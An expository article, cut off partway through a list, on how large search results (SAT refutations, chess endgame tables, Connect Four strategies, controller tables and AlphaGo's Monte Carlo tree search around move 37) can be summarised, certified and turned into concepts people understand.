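# Making search-based reasoning understandable: how very large explanations are summarised and turned into human concepts

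## Why explaining a search is harder than reporting its answer

A search program solves a problem by trying options one after another, following each to its consequences and going back when one fails. Chess and Go engines work this way, as do many theorem provers and SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. The options the program considers form a search tree, in which each branch is one sequence of choices.

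A search usually returns a short answer, such as a move, a timetable or the word "impossible". The reasons for that answer are spread across the whole search tree, which may have far more branches than anyone could read. Researchers have tried to summarise such trees, to check them without reading them through, and to replace them with concepts that a person can apply to the next problem. How well these approaches can work depends first on how large the justification for an answer has to be.

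### Answering every reply

A game with four counters illustrates the problem. Two players take turns removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. Only five games are possible, written here as the numbers taken on each turn: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2. The first player can force a win by taking one counter. Three remain, so the first player can then take the last two if the opponent takes one, or the last one if the opponent takes two.

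That justification uses two of the five lines, 1-1-2 and 1-2-1. It needs only one move at each of the winner's turns, because the winner chooses, but it needs every legal move at each of the opponent's turns, because the opponent may play any of them. If it omits even one reply, it doesn't prove the win.

Suppose a game offers 10 moves per turn and lasts 10 turns. The full tree has 10¹⁰ lines. A winning strategy has only 10⁵, because it needs just one move at each of the winner's five turns, though it must cover all ten replies at each of the opponent's five. Someone reading one line per second would need about 317 years for the tree and about 28 hours for the strategy. But the strategy still grows exponentially with the length of the game. With b moves per turn and d turns, the tree has b^d lines and the strategy about b^(d/2), so every two extra turns multiply the number of lines in the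 strategy by b.

For real games, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give rough values of b and d: about 35 moves over 80 turns in chess and 250 over 150 in Go. The same arithmetic then gives:

| Game | Moves per turn | Turns | Lines in the full tree | Lines in a winning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy game | 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
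| Chess | 35 | 80 | 3 × 10¹²³ | 6 × 10⁶¹ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 5 × 10³⁵⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁷⁹ |

Different lines of play often reach the same position, so a program can save space by storing each position once. Even then, there can be too many positions to store, since a full-sized Go board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones.

No engine examines nearly this much. Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, to cut the tree in two ways. It stops a line early and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning, and it mostly searches the moves that look promising so far. The resulting tree is far smaller than a winning strategy, but it doesn't prove that the chosen move wins. A reply that AlphaGo barely searched could refute the move, and part of the case for the move is the network's estimates of positions where the search stopped. Anyone explaining such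 a move has to account for these estimates as well as the branches.

### When the answer is that nothing works

SAT problems have no opponent, but there is a similar gap. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes a SAT problem as a row of on/off switches with a list of rules. One rule might require that switch 1 or switch 3 be on whenever switch 2 is on. A solution is a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings. If one of them works, the solver can print it, and a patient person can check it against each rule. If none works, the plainest proof is a list of all 10³⁰ settings, each with a rule that it breaks.

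Route planning is lopsided in the same way. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the tour on 18 March 2003, and its length, 855,597 units, can be verified by addition. By June of that year, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. Closing the remaining gap of 69 units took until 20 May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. All that work went into proving that no shorter tour existed, and the tour itself stayed the same.

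Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, calls the two sides NP and coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a proof that a computer can check quickly and whose length stays below a fixed power of the problem's length. "Do these rules have a solution?" is in NP because a solution serves as the certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. "Do these rules have no solution?" is in coNP because a solution proves the "no". The hard case is proving a "yes" to this second question, which means showing that no solution exists.

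In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave a very permissive definition of a proof system, which *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) restates. A proof system is any checking program that takes a formula and a purported proof, accepts at least one proof of every tautology (a formula true under all settings), and rejects every purported proof of any other formula. Proofs can be any length. A system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length exists if and only if NP = coNP. A set of rules has no solution exactly when its negation is a tautology, so the same condition determines whether there is a system in which every unsolvable set of rules has a polynomial-length proof that no solution exists.

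Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. Krajicek (2026), in *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators*, derives the difference from a hypothesis about a particular search problem and an assumption about models of arithmetic, and describes the assumption as open. Even if the classes do differ, the conclusion is about formulas in general, and many impossible formulas still have short refutations, such as any that require switch 1 to be both on and off.

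The bounds improved a little in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that SAT with three switches per rule needs time 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of switches. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to a power that grows like n·log log n/√(log n). A machine can repeat and check a run of the algorithm, so "no solution" now has certificates whose length is at most about the running time. These certificates are still enormous. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant hidden in the bound were 3, the guarantee would beat trying every setting only beyond about 10¹²⁶ switches.

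Games are harder still. To study them at all, theorists have to let the board grow, since a finite table would settle any fixed board. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, review what is known:

- David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved Go PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The standard example of such a problem is itself a game, in which one player sets the odd-numbered variables of a formula to make it true and the other sets the even-numbered ones to make it false.
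- J. M. Robson proved Go under Japanese rules EXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No program can decide all such positions in polynomial time, and this holds whatever the answer to P versus NP.
- Chinese rules forbid any whole-board position from recurring, so the legal moves depend on the entire history of the game. Bläser and Czerner proved this version complete for exponential memory when a compact circuit encodes the history. Without that circuit, the question Robson raised in 1984 is still open.

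If every won Go position under Japanese rules had a short certificate, EXP would be contained in NP. Hardly anyone expects that, though nobody has ruled it out. These theorems do not apply to a single position on a 19 × 19 board, which may have a simple explanation.

### Record, certificate and explanation

With 100 counters instead of four, the counter game has about 5.7 × 10²⁰ possible lines. The first player wins by taking one counter, which leaves 99, and then answering each of the opponent's moves so that the two moves together remove three. The opponent has two options at each of 33 turns, so the winning strategy has 2³³ lines, about 8.6 billion. Yet a child can learn it as one rule: always leave a multiple of three. This works because the opponent can take only one or two counters, so the first player can always bring the total removed to three.

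The record is everything the search did, including dead ends. The 8.6 billion lines are a certificate, the part of the record that is enough for a machine to check the answer. A certificate could be much smaller, since a table with one winning reply per position would need fewer than 100 entries. The sentence about multiples of three, together with its reason, is an explanation, which lets a person see why the answer holds and work out new cases.

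A summary shortens an explanation by leaving parts out. It might give only the most likely line of play, or report only that the program won every game after taking one counter. In either case, the reader has to trust that the missing part is fine. An abstraction instead introduces a term, such as "multiple of three", that lets one statement cover many cases. Because it omits no case, the reader can check all of them at once. However, somebody has to find the term, and nothing in a list of 8.6 billion lines indicates what it is.

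The sentence is also true of the game but may not describe how the program chose its moves, since an engine that used brute force never divided anything by three. A faithful explanation gives the reasons the program's answer depended on, and for some purposes, such as debugging, it is more useful even if it is less elegant.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows the same split between certificate and explanation in research mathematics. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, for a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The checked proof is a certificate, but Russell Impagliazzo, who formulated the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, was still uneasy. The News International's *AI models challenge one of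 Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

Dias and Lima then wrote the kind of account Impagliazzo had found missing, for readers who know school algebra. The task is to count the switch settings that obey all the rules, which is hard because the rules link the switches. The method builds a family of related puzzles, one for each value of a number T, with the original at T = 0. At certain other values, the puzzle nearly splits into small groups of switches whose valid settings are easy to count separately. The count is a polynomial in T, so a few of these easy counts determine the count at T = 0. In their three-switch example, the count is 5 − 2T. The puzzle splits at T = 1, where the count is 3, and the slope of −2 then gives 5 at T = 0. A reader can confirm this by listing the eight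 settings. The account explains one proof that the hypothesis is false, but not the other, which uses a different argument and gives OpenAI's sharpest bound.

One reason to want more than a machine-checkable certificate is that a certificate covers only the problem that somebody wrote down. A planning program for a remote robot searches over a model of what the robot's actions do, toward a goal that its designers specified. Both the model and the goal are approximations. If the model omits something important, a plan can be provably correct according to the model but disastrous in practice, and checking it against the same model will not reveal the problem. A person who understands the plan might notice. If the plan has only a few actions, reading it is enough to understand it. Explaining a large search requires a vocabulary for describing a whole subtree at once, and the right subtree depends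 on the question. For example, an answer to "why not the northern route?" must describe the part of the tree in which that route fails. The case for intelligible AI is usually made about neural networks trained on data, but it applies equally to search, and even more to programs like AlphaGo that combine the two.

### One result, several explanations

Six rules for a dinner party have no solution:

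1. Ann comes.
2. If Ann comes, Ben comes.
3. Ben does not come.
4. If Ann comes, Cal comes.
5. Cal does not come.
6. Ben and Cal do not both come.

The record of a brute-force search consists of eight guest lists, each of which breaks a rule. A shorter explanation lists only a group of rules that conflict with each other. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, as a set of conditions that has no solution but gains one when any single condition is removed. This formula has exactly three MUSes: rules 1, 2 and 3; rules 1, 4 and 5; and rules 1, 2, 4 and 6.

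*Graph Pruning for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2024) treats each minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) as one minimal explanation of the failure, and recommends listing several to find a good one. A result's explanation space is the set of all correct accounts of it, from the full record down to the shortest argument. The dinner party's space is small enough to view in full, but a formula can have exponentially many MUSes. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) compared two programs for listing them, with an hour per problem, and both completed the list on only 24 of the SAT benchmarks.

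The explanation a person receives affects what they can do. A host who has heard only about rules 1, 4 and 5 will wrongly conclude that inviting Cal, and so dropping rule 5, solves the problem. Rules 1, 2 and 3 would still clash. The host's explanation was correct and minimal, but it led to a wrong prediction. Uninviting Ann does solve the problem, because rule 1 belongs to all three subsets, but the host would need to know about more than one subset to see that.

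Minimal subsets are also limited because they reduce the number of conditions a reader must look at without shortening the reasoning from those conditions to the contradiction. A reader can follow that reasoning in their head when there are three rules, but a minimal subset can have thousands of rules and require a proof that nobody can read.

### Testing whether somebody understands

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a weak test, because psychologists have found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. A better test is whether people can then check the result without trusting the program, predict the program's next answer, or solve new problems of the same kind on their own.

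A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A player with a table of winning replies for 100 counters can check any line of that game but won't know what to do with 130. A player who knows about multiples of three can handle any pile, but can't predict the engine's move when it must play with 99 counters left, because both moves lose and the engine's choice may depend on which one it tried first. A third person who has watched the engine for an afternoon might predict that it always takes one counter in such positions, without knowing that they are lost.

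New problems also vary in how much understanding they require. The rule of leaving a multiple of three still works if the game starts with 130 counters instead of 100. It fails if players may take up to three counters, but a person who remembers why it worked will switch to leaving multiples of four. Someone who only memorised the rule will keep leaving multiples of three and lose.

### Selman's hypothesis

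In their 2017 slides *Scaling-up AI Systems*, Selman, Gomes and Williams disputed that people will understand less and less of what programs do as the programs keep getting better at problems from the harder complexity classes. They ranked the classes by difficulty, with sorting near the bottom, then SAT and scheduling, then planning and chess of bounded length, and Go near the top. Bart Selman's hypothesis is that people may still be able to understand the behaviour and decisions of programs that solve the harder problems.

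In earlier work on automated reasoning, Selman and colleagues found that solving problems with millions of variables often depended on a few dozen "backdoor variables", which make the rest of the problem easy once they have values. The machine can identify these variables, and in that sense explain itself. This led the group to ask for which hard problems short witnesses exist in the typical case.

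The argument depends heavily on the word "typical", because hardness results describe the worst instances as problems grow, and the problems people care about may have far more structure, as the counter game does. But the evidence for the hypothesis comes from only one kind of reasoning. Even with a list of thirty key on/off variables, there are still about a billion settings, and the list shows where the difficulty is without explaining why the answer is what it is.

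Selman and colleagues also offered a challenge based on a conjecture of Paul Erdős about sequences of +1s and −1s. The running total must stay within the range from −2 to +2 whether one adds every term, every second term, every third, and so on. A sequence of 1,160 terms can meet this condition, and it fits on a page, where anyone can check it. The 2014 machine proof that no sequence of 1,161 terms can do so took up 8 gigabytes. Selman and colleagues conjectured that a version of this proof accessible to people probably exists. Terence Tao had already proved Erdős's full conjecture, for every range, in 2015, with an argument that mathematicians can read, but his argument does not yield the cut-off at 1,161 that the machine proof establishes.

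## Chess endgame tables: turning perfect play into rules

Chess endings with only a few pieces are good for testing Selman's hypothesis. Programs have solved them completely, so researchers can check a proposed explanation against every position. Since the 1970s, people have also tried to turn these solutions into rules that a player could learn.

### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame table covers every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes the standard way to find all of White's wins:

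1. Mark every position in which Black is to move and has already lost, for example by checkmate.
2. Step back one White move. If White can reach a marked position, White wins, so mark the earlier position too.
3. Step back one Black move. Black is lost only if every legal move leads to a marked position. The program keeps a count of Black's remaining moves and marks the position when none are left.
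4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

This saves a lot of work because the program never has to work out a position's result twice. For king and pawn against king, where the longest win takes 38 half-moves (moves by one player), Shapiro estimated that the whole table needs about 7.6 million data accesses. A naive forward search would need around 8³⁸ for each position.

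Some tables record only whether a position is won. Others, such as those described in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Edwards' Tablebases*, use one byte per position to record either the number of moves to mate or that the position is drawn or illegal. A program with such a table plays perfectly by looking up the result of each legal move.

Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated one seven-piece set in five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of memory. Lichess users put the set at 423,836,835,667,331 positions of about 0.3 bits each, or roughly 16 terabytes.

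The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 1,097 half-moves, or 549 moves by White. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists it under queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. In the line printed in Lichess' *mate in 549 lol*, White turns the pawn into a knight and doesn't win the rook until move 509. A commenter on Chess Stack Exchange's *Timeline for What is the longest known 7-piece checkmate?* thought the play became comprehensible around move 498, or perhaps earlier for grandmasters. Chessdom judged that without the table no human could win a related 545-move position against a modern program. A reader can check any of these moves by looking up the alternatives and still not know what White is trying to achieve over the next twenty moves.

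### Growing a decision tree

In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan tried to compress part of the king-and-rook versus king-and-knight endgame. The task was to tell whether the side with the knight would lose within a few moves. Michie (1982) described the patterns as easy for chess masters to recognise but effectively impossible to program.

Quinlan wrote a list of questions about a position. Many positions have the same answers, and one version of the problem had only 428 distinct combinations of answers. The program ID3 then built a decision tree, a flowchart in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3 in detail.

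ID3 chooses the question with the highest information gain at each step. If a fraction p of the positions in a group are wins, the group's entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when half are wins and 0 when all or none are. The gain is the group's entropy before the question minus the size-weighted average entropy of the smaller groups the question creates.

Take eight positions in which White has a pawn about to promote and Black has a rook. Four are wins for White and four are not, so the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose two questions divide them like this:

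| Question | Yes | No | Entropy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | 2 won | 2 won, 4 not | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | 1 won, 3 not | 3 won, 1 not | 0.811 | 0.189 |

Guessing the more common result in each group would lead to two mistakes with either question. ID3 picks the rook question because it settles the result of two positions. It then repeats the calculation on the other six until each group has a single result.

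With a large table, ID3 grows a tree from a small sample, adds some of the positions that the tree gets wrong to the sample, and grows a new tree. It repeats this until the tree makes no mistakes on the full table. The tree can then replace the table, at least for determining who wins. Shapiro notes that Quinlan's trees ran about five times as efficiently as the best descriptions written by people. However, the rules that such programs produced tended to be opaque to the people using them.

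### Letting experts supply the concepts

Shapiro and Tim Niblett's remedy was "structured induction". A chess expert splits the problem into named subproblems, and splits those again until a programmer can code each remaining question. ID3 then grows a small decision tree for each subproblem, starting with those at the lowest level. Each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it.

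Their harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and White to move. This ending has 209,718 legal positions, and Shapiro found no chess book that covered it. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied many of the examples. The finished hierarchy has nine trees. The top one asks these questions in order:

| Question | If yes | Positions settled |
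|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is a check that forces the king to step aside and expose a piece behind it, in this case the new queen. The question about delays has its own tree, with branches for mate threats, checks, double attacks and a White king that blocks its own pawn.

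After 101 examples and four weeks of work, the rules were wrong on 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Another six weeks of work reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro had no complete table to compare the rules with until then. Once he had one, he corrected the remaining errors in under two hours, helped by a feature that printed the program's reasons. The comparison also exposed an error in the table, which listed a stalemate as a White win.

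The readable versions weren't smaller. All the trees below classify every position correctly, and the single trees are among the smallest that ID3 found over many runs:

| Ending | Positions | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn v king | 83,622 | 79 | 83 |
| King and pawn on a7 v king and rook | 209,718 | 82 | 108 |

The experts contributed a way of dividing the problem. For the rook ending, 61 examples were enough to build the hierarchy. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the hierarchy, the resulting trees were right on 72.1% of positions on average, compared with 62% for answering "won" every time. In Shapiro's work, the concepts came from people. Other researchers have since used compression to find reusable lemmas, or extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

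Shapiro also turned the rules into an English manual, but he reports no trial in which players learned from it. The evidence that anyone gained understanding is mostly about Shapiro himself. He knew nothing of the ending when he started, and later found that he could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. But he had helped to build the rules, which teaches much more than reading them does.

Robert Reinke, a graduate student, adapted the hierarchy to find Black's wins in the same ending, and White's wins with the pawn on b7. Each adaptation took about two weeks. Many ideas carried over, but the old divisions didn't always suit the new ending, and delayed skewers ended up in three separate parts of the b7 hierarchy.

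### The human window

Donald Michie, who encouraged Shapiro's work at Edinburgh, used the term "human window" for the range of representations that people can use. Rules that a person can both remember and apply at the board fall within this window. They lie between a full table, which needs almost no calculation but far too much memory, and a short search program, which is easy to remember but which nobody can run in their head. Shapiro similarly required that a person be able to understand the rules and check them mentally on any example. From his experiments, he suggested a limit of about seven questions in a row, each of which either gives the answer or leads to the next.

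Fitting a tree inside the window may reduce its accuracy. Shapiro cut one king-and-pawn tree from 17 nodes to 13 by dropping two questions about special cases, and the shorter tree still gave the right answer for 99.998% of the positions it covered. This seems a good trade for a learner, although the shorter tree is no longer a certificate.

The number of nodes is a poor guide to whether a tree is understandable, partly because the hierarchies were larger, but also because a single node can contain a complicated test. For example, "Can White safely capture the rook?" is one node but takes 15 statements of code, and a player who can't answer it can't use the tree. In the king-and-pawn ending, where Shapiro had a table from the start, he often altered a test just to fix a single error. The finished trees were perfectly accurate, but he found the tests cumbersome and opaque.

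A decision tree can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The experts had proposed a question about checkmate for the rook ending, but ID3 left it out because other questions already covered those positions. When White was checkmated, the program correctly reported that White hadn't won, but gave a delay to promotion as the reason. This accurately described how the program reached its answer, but would have misled a student.

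### From a verdict to a plan

A player can know that a position is won without knowing how to win it. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) proposed a method for dividing an endgame into stages with different objectives. They wanted play that, like a human expert's, reached its goals reliably, even if it took longer than necessary.

*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko, 2009) studies a notoriously awkward endgame, mating with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. A program learned rules for when to pursue which goal, then searched for a position that the rules handled badly. A chess expert explained the position, sometimes adding a new concept, and the program learned the rules again.

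The result was an ordered list of goals. A player looks a few moves ahead and pursues the highest goal within reach. The goals near the top are to deliver mate and to confine Black's king beside the right corner. The right corner is one of the same colour as the bishop's squares, where White can force mate. The goals lower down are to block the king's route to the wrong corner and to bring the pieces closer.

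This plan doesn't have to match the table move for move. Perfect play needs at most 33 moves, and the rules of chess allow 50 without a capture or pawn move, so a learner can waste 17 even from the worst starting position. Three chess teachers reviewed the instructions and considered them suitable for teaching, partly because the intermediate goals were clear. Their judgement is better evidence than the programmers' own opinion, but it doesn't show whether pupils taught this way deliver mate more often.

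### Connect Four with nine rules

Victor Allis wrote his 1988 thesis on Connect Four, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns of six squares and try to get four in a row. He started with strategic rules and proved each one correct, instead of extracting rules from a finished table.

The simplest of his nine rules is Claimeven. Whenever the first player drops a disc, the second player drops one directly on top of it, and so gets every square in rows 2, 4 and 6. Every vertical or diagonal line of four includes a square in one of those rows, so the first player can win only with a horizontal line in row 1, 3 or 5. Another rule, Baseinverse, uses two squares that are both available now. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other.

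Allis's program, VICTOR, looked for a set of rules that blocked all of the opponent's possible lines without interfering with one another. Finding one proved that the player could at least draw, so VICTOR didn't need to search further from that position. VICTOR combined the rules with search to prove that the first player wins by starting in the middle column.

A person could follow each rule and its proof, but the full winning strategy still relied on a database of about half a million positions. The rules make it clear why many lines can stop early, though the opening remains a large list of cases. A 2025 project called WeakC4 reduced the list to several thousand positions, largely by choosing winning moves that lead quickly to positions where a simple fixed pattern of replies is enough to win. The shorter list fits in a single diagram but is still too long for most people to memorise.

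### Controllers for machines

Engineers face a similar problem when a program exhaustively searches a model of a machine and produces a table of safe actions for every state. Shapiro describes a Dutch steel mill where, in 1975, operators didn't fully understand a new automatic control system. They intervened only once something was obviously wrong, and the delay let productivity fall below that of plants with traditional controls.

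In 2020 Pranav Ashok and colleagues released dtControl, which converts such tables into decision trees. One table for a car's cruise control had 295,615 entries, and a standard tree-growing method reduced it to 987 nodes. Another, for a truck with a trailer, went from 1,386,211 entries to 338,283 nodes, which is still too many for a person to read.

The tree can be much smaller when the table allows several safe actions in the same state. dtControl can then keep one action per state, chosen so that many states share the same action. This gave trees with fewer than ten decision nodes in five of the ten cases Ashok and colleagues tried. The new controller is still safe in the model, but an engineer can't tell from the tree which other actions would have been safe.

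dtControl can also shorten a tree by testing a weighted sum of several measurements in one question. Such a sum may correspond to nothing an engineer has a name for, so the tree gets smaller while each question gets harder to interpret. Version 2.0, released in 2021, lets engineers suggest the questions themselves, including formulas from the physics of the machine. This is close to what Kopec and Shapiro did by hand.

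Muqsit Azeem and colleagues (2025) have since used decision trees for systems too large to search. They solved small versions of a problem exactly, learned a tree from the solutions, and applied it to much larger versions. The trees often performed well on the larger versions, but a tree that is exact on the small ones is not guaranteed to be exact on these.

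## AlphaGo: explaining a move from its search tree

Full-sized Go has no complete table like those for chess endings, so AlphaGo had to rely on a partial search and estimates. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world championships, by four games to one, and some of its moves surprised the professional commentators. The search recorded a lot about each of those moves, and researchers have since tried to turn such records into answers people can use.

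### One cycle of the search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds its tree one simulation at a time. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee was newer, so its settings may have differed.

For every move in the tree, AlphaGo stores three numbers:

- The prior, P, is the policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human player is to choose the move. The network learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time.
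- The visit count, N, is the number of simulations that have gone through the move.
- The value, Q, is the average result of those simulations for the player making the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A Q of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

Each simulation then has four stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score, where score = Q + 5 × P × √T / (1 + N). T is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position. AlphaGo repeats this at each new position until it reaches the edge of the tree.
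2. Expansion. Once a move at the edge has had more than about 40 visits, AlphaGo adds the resulting position to the tree and runs the policy network on it to get priors for the next moves.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates the result, v, from the position at the edge. A much faster and weaker policy also plays the game out to the end, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo averages v and z.
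4. Backup. AlphaGo adds 1 to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new result.

The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has neglected. It shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose a position has only three legal moves and 900 simulations have passed through it, so √T is 30:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
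|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 599 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.39 | 292 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.306 |

AlphaGo follows C, which people would hardly ever play, because its nine earlier simulations went well. The value network values the position after C at 0.20, and the nine playouts were five wins and four losses. This time the playout ends in a loss, so the simulation's result is the average of 0.20 and −1, or −0.40. That lowers C's Q to 0.10 and its score to 0.236, so the next simulation follows A.

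When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most visited move, because an outlier affects a move's visit count less than its average value. If a different move has the highest value, as C did before its last simulation, AlphaGo searches for longer.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely press because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move surprised him. Fan Hui found it odd at first and then called it beautiful. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, said that the program estimated a high chance of winning from the middle of the game. The American Go E-Journal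 reported that the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A probability that low would make the search slow to try the move. Suppose P was exactly 0.0001, the best alternative scored 0.1, and an unvisited move had a Q of 0. Under the selection formula, the bonus for move 37 would exceed 0.1 only after 40,000 simulations, and would fall below 0.01 by the time the move had ten visits. AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's output before using it, so the real figures would be different, but the search could have kept returning to the move only if its simulations went well. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, also concludes that the move must have had a very high value.

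The explanation in AlphaGo's search record is that people hardly ever play move 37, but simulations that included it had good results. This explanation is probably faithful, but it is of little use to a Go player.

The record also contains a favoured line of play, which follows the most visited move at each turn. Silver and colleagues published one such line from an informal game against Fan Hui, along with the priors, visit shares and both kinds of value estimate. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one in AlphaGo's line, but in his commentary after the game he preferred AlphaGo's. A strong player can therefore learn something about a position from a favoured line.

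The line still wouldn't explain move 37. It includes only one reply at each of Lee's turns, while the case for the move depends on what happens after his other possible replies. One way to deal with this is to let an opponent choose which line to examine, as in debate. The line also leaves out the other moves AlphaGo could have played, and it stops in the middle of the game, at a position whose value is given only as a number.

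People came up with their own explanations of move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, linked it to two earlier moves. AlphaGo had threatened to cut Lee's stones at move 15, much earlier than professionals usually would, and had added a stone at move 29. Kierulf argued that move 37, a shoulder hit, made the whole plan work, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. This explanation gives the stones a purpose, so a player could use it in other games. But Kierulf worked it out from the board, and AlphaGo's estimates may have depended on something else. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the later program KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that the move was strong, but it doesn't explain why.

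DeepMind's own commentaries divided the work between program and people in the same way. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that Fan Hui wrote them with two stronger professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. In the commentary on game five, DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, AlphaGo gives White a 56% chance after move 26. The experts explain that the move protected the corner and reduced Black's prospects at the top.

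Professionals also learned from patterns across many positions. In a complicated corner opening known as the Magic Sword, AlphaGo often gave up access to the centre in return for territory. DeepMind explained in human terms that Black's wall of stones facing the centre is worth less than it appears. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, later tried the line in a tournament and won. One win is little evidence that the line is good, but Kim had a new option that most players wouldn't have considered.

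### Why, why not and what if

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, started from the questions a user might ask. They built an explainer for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, in which players race to get a piece across the board. It answers each question from a different part of the tree:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why this move? | The favoured line with the main alternatives, and how simulations through this move differ from those through all the others |
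| Why not that move? | The favoured line after each of the two moves, and a closer comparison of their results |
| What if the game went this way? | The visits, values and preferred moves at any recorded position the user chooses |
| What if you looked harder at that move? | The results of extra simulations that start with the move |
| What if the opponent gave this reply? | The results of a new search in which the opponent always gives it |

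To shorten the tree, the explainer prunes it to a few relevant positions and then summarises everything below each one. The summaries use events that players already care about, such as losing a particular piece or completing a particular row of four, and give the share of simulations in which each event happened. For example, White's most advanced piece might survive in 80% of simulations after the recommended move and in 40% after the user's.

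A beginner can understand that answer, but it has two problems. Somebody has to list the events beforehand, so the answer can't include a reason that isn't on the list. For example, an explainer of this kind could have described move 37 in terms of territory, but not in terms of an idea that nobody had named. Also, the share of simulations in which an event happens is not the probability that it will happen in the game. If a piece survives in 95% of simulations, the other 5% may contain the one reply that a good opponent would play.

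Searching the same position again can also produce a different tree and a different recommended move, as Baier and Kaisers point out. AlphaGo used random playouts and randomly chose how to rotate or reflect the board before each network evaluation.

Baier and Kaisers did not test their explainer on users, but they describe a related method by Silva, Lelis and Bowling for teaching curling. It shows the learner several outcomes that look much like the expected one but have very different values. The learner can then work out which detail matters, which a list of visit counts does not help them do.

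### Checking the tree with logic

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kinds of question to public transport. Each time a passenger requests a trip, MCTS assigns it to one of the available vehicles. The intended users are dispatchers who know the service well but nothing about search.

Computation tree logic is a language for statements about branching futures. In this language, AG means "in every future, at every step". The explainer works as follows:

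1. The dispatcher fills in the blanks in a prepared question, such as whether a certain passenger will be picked up on time.
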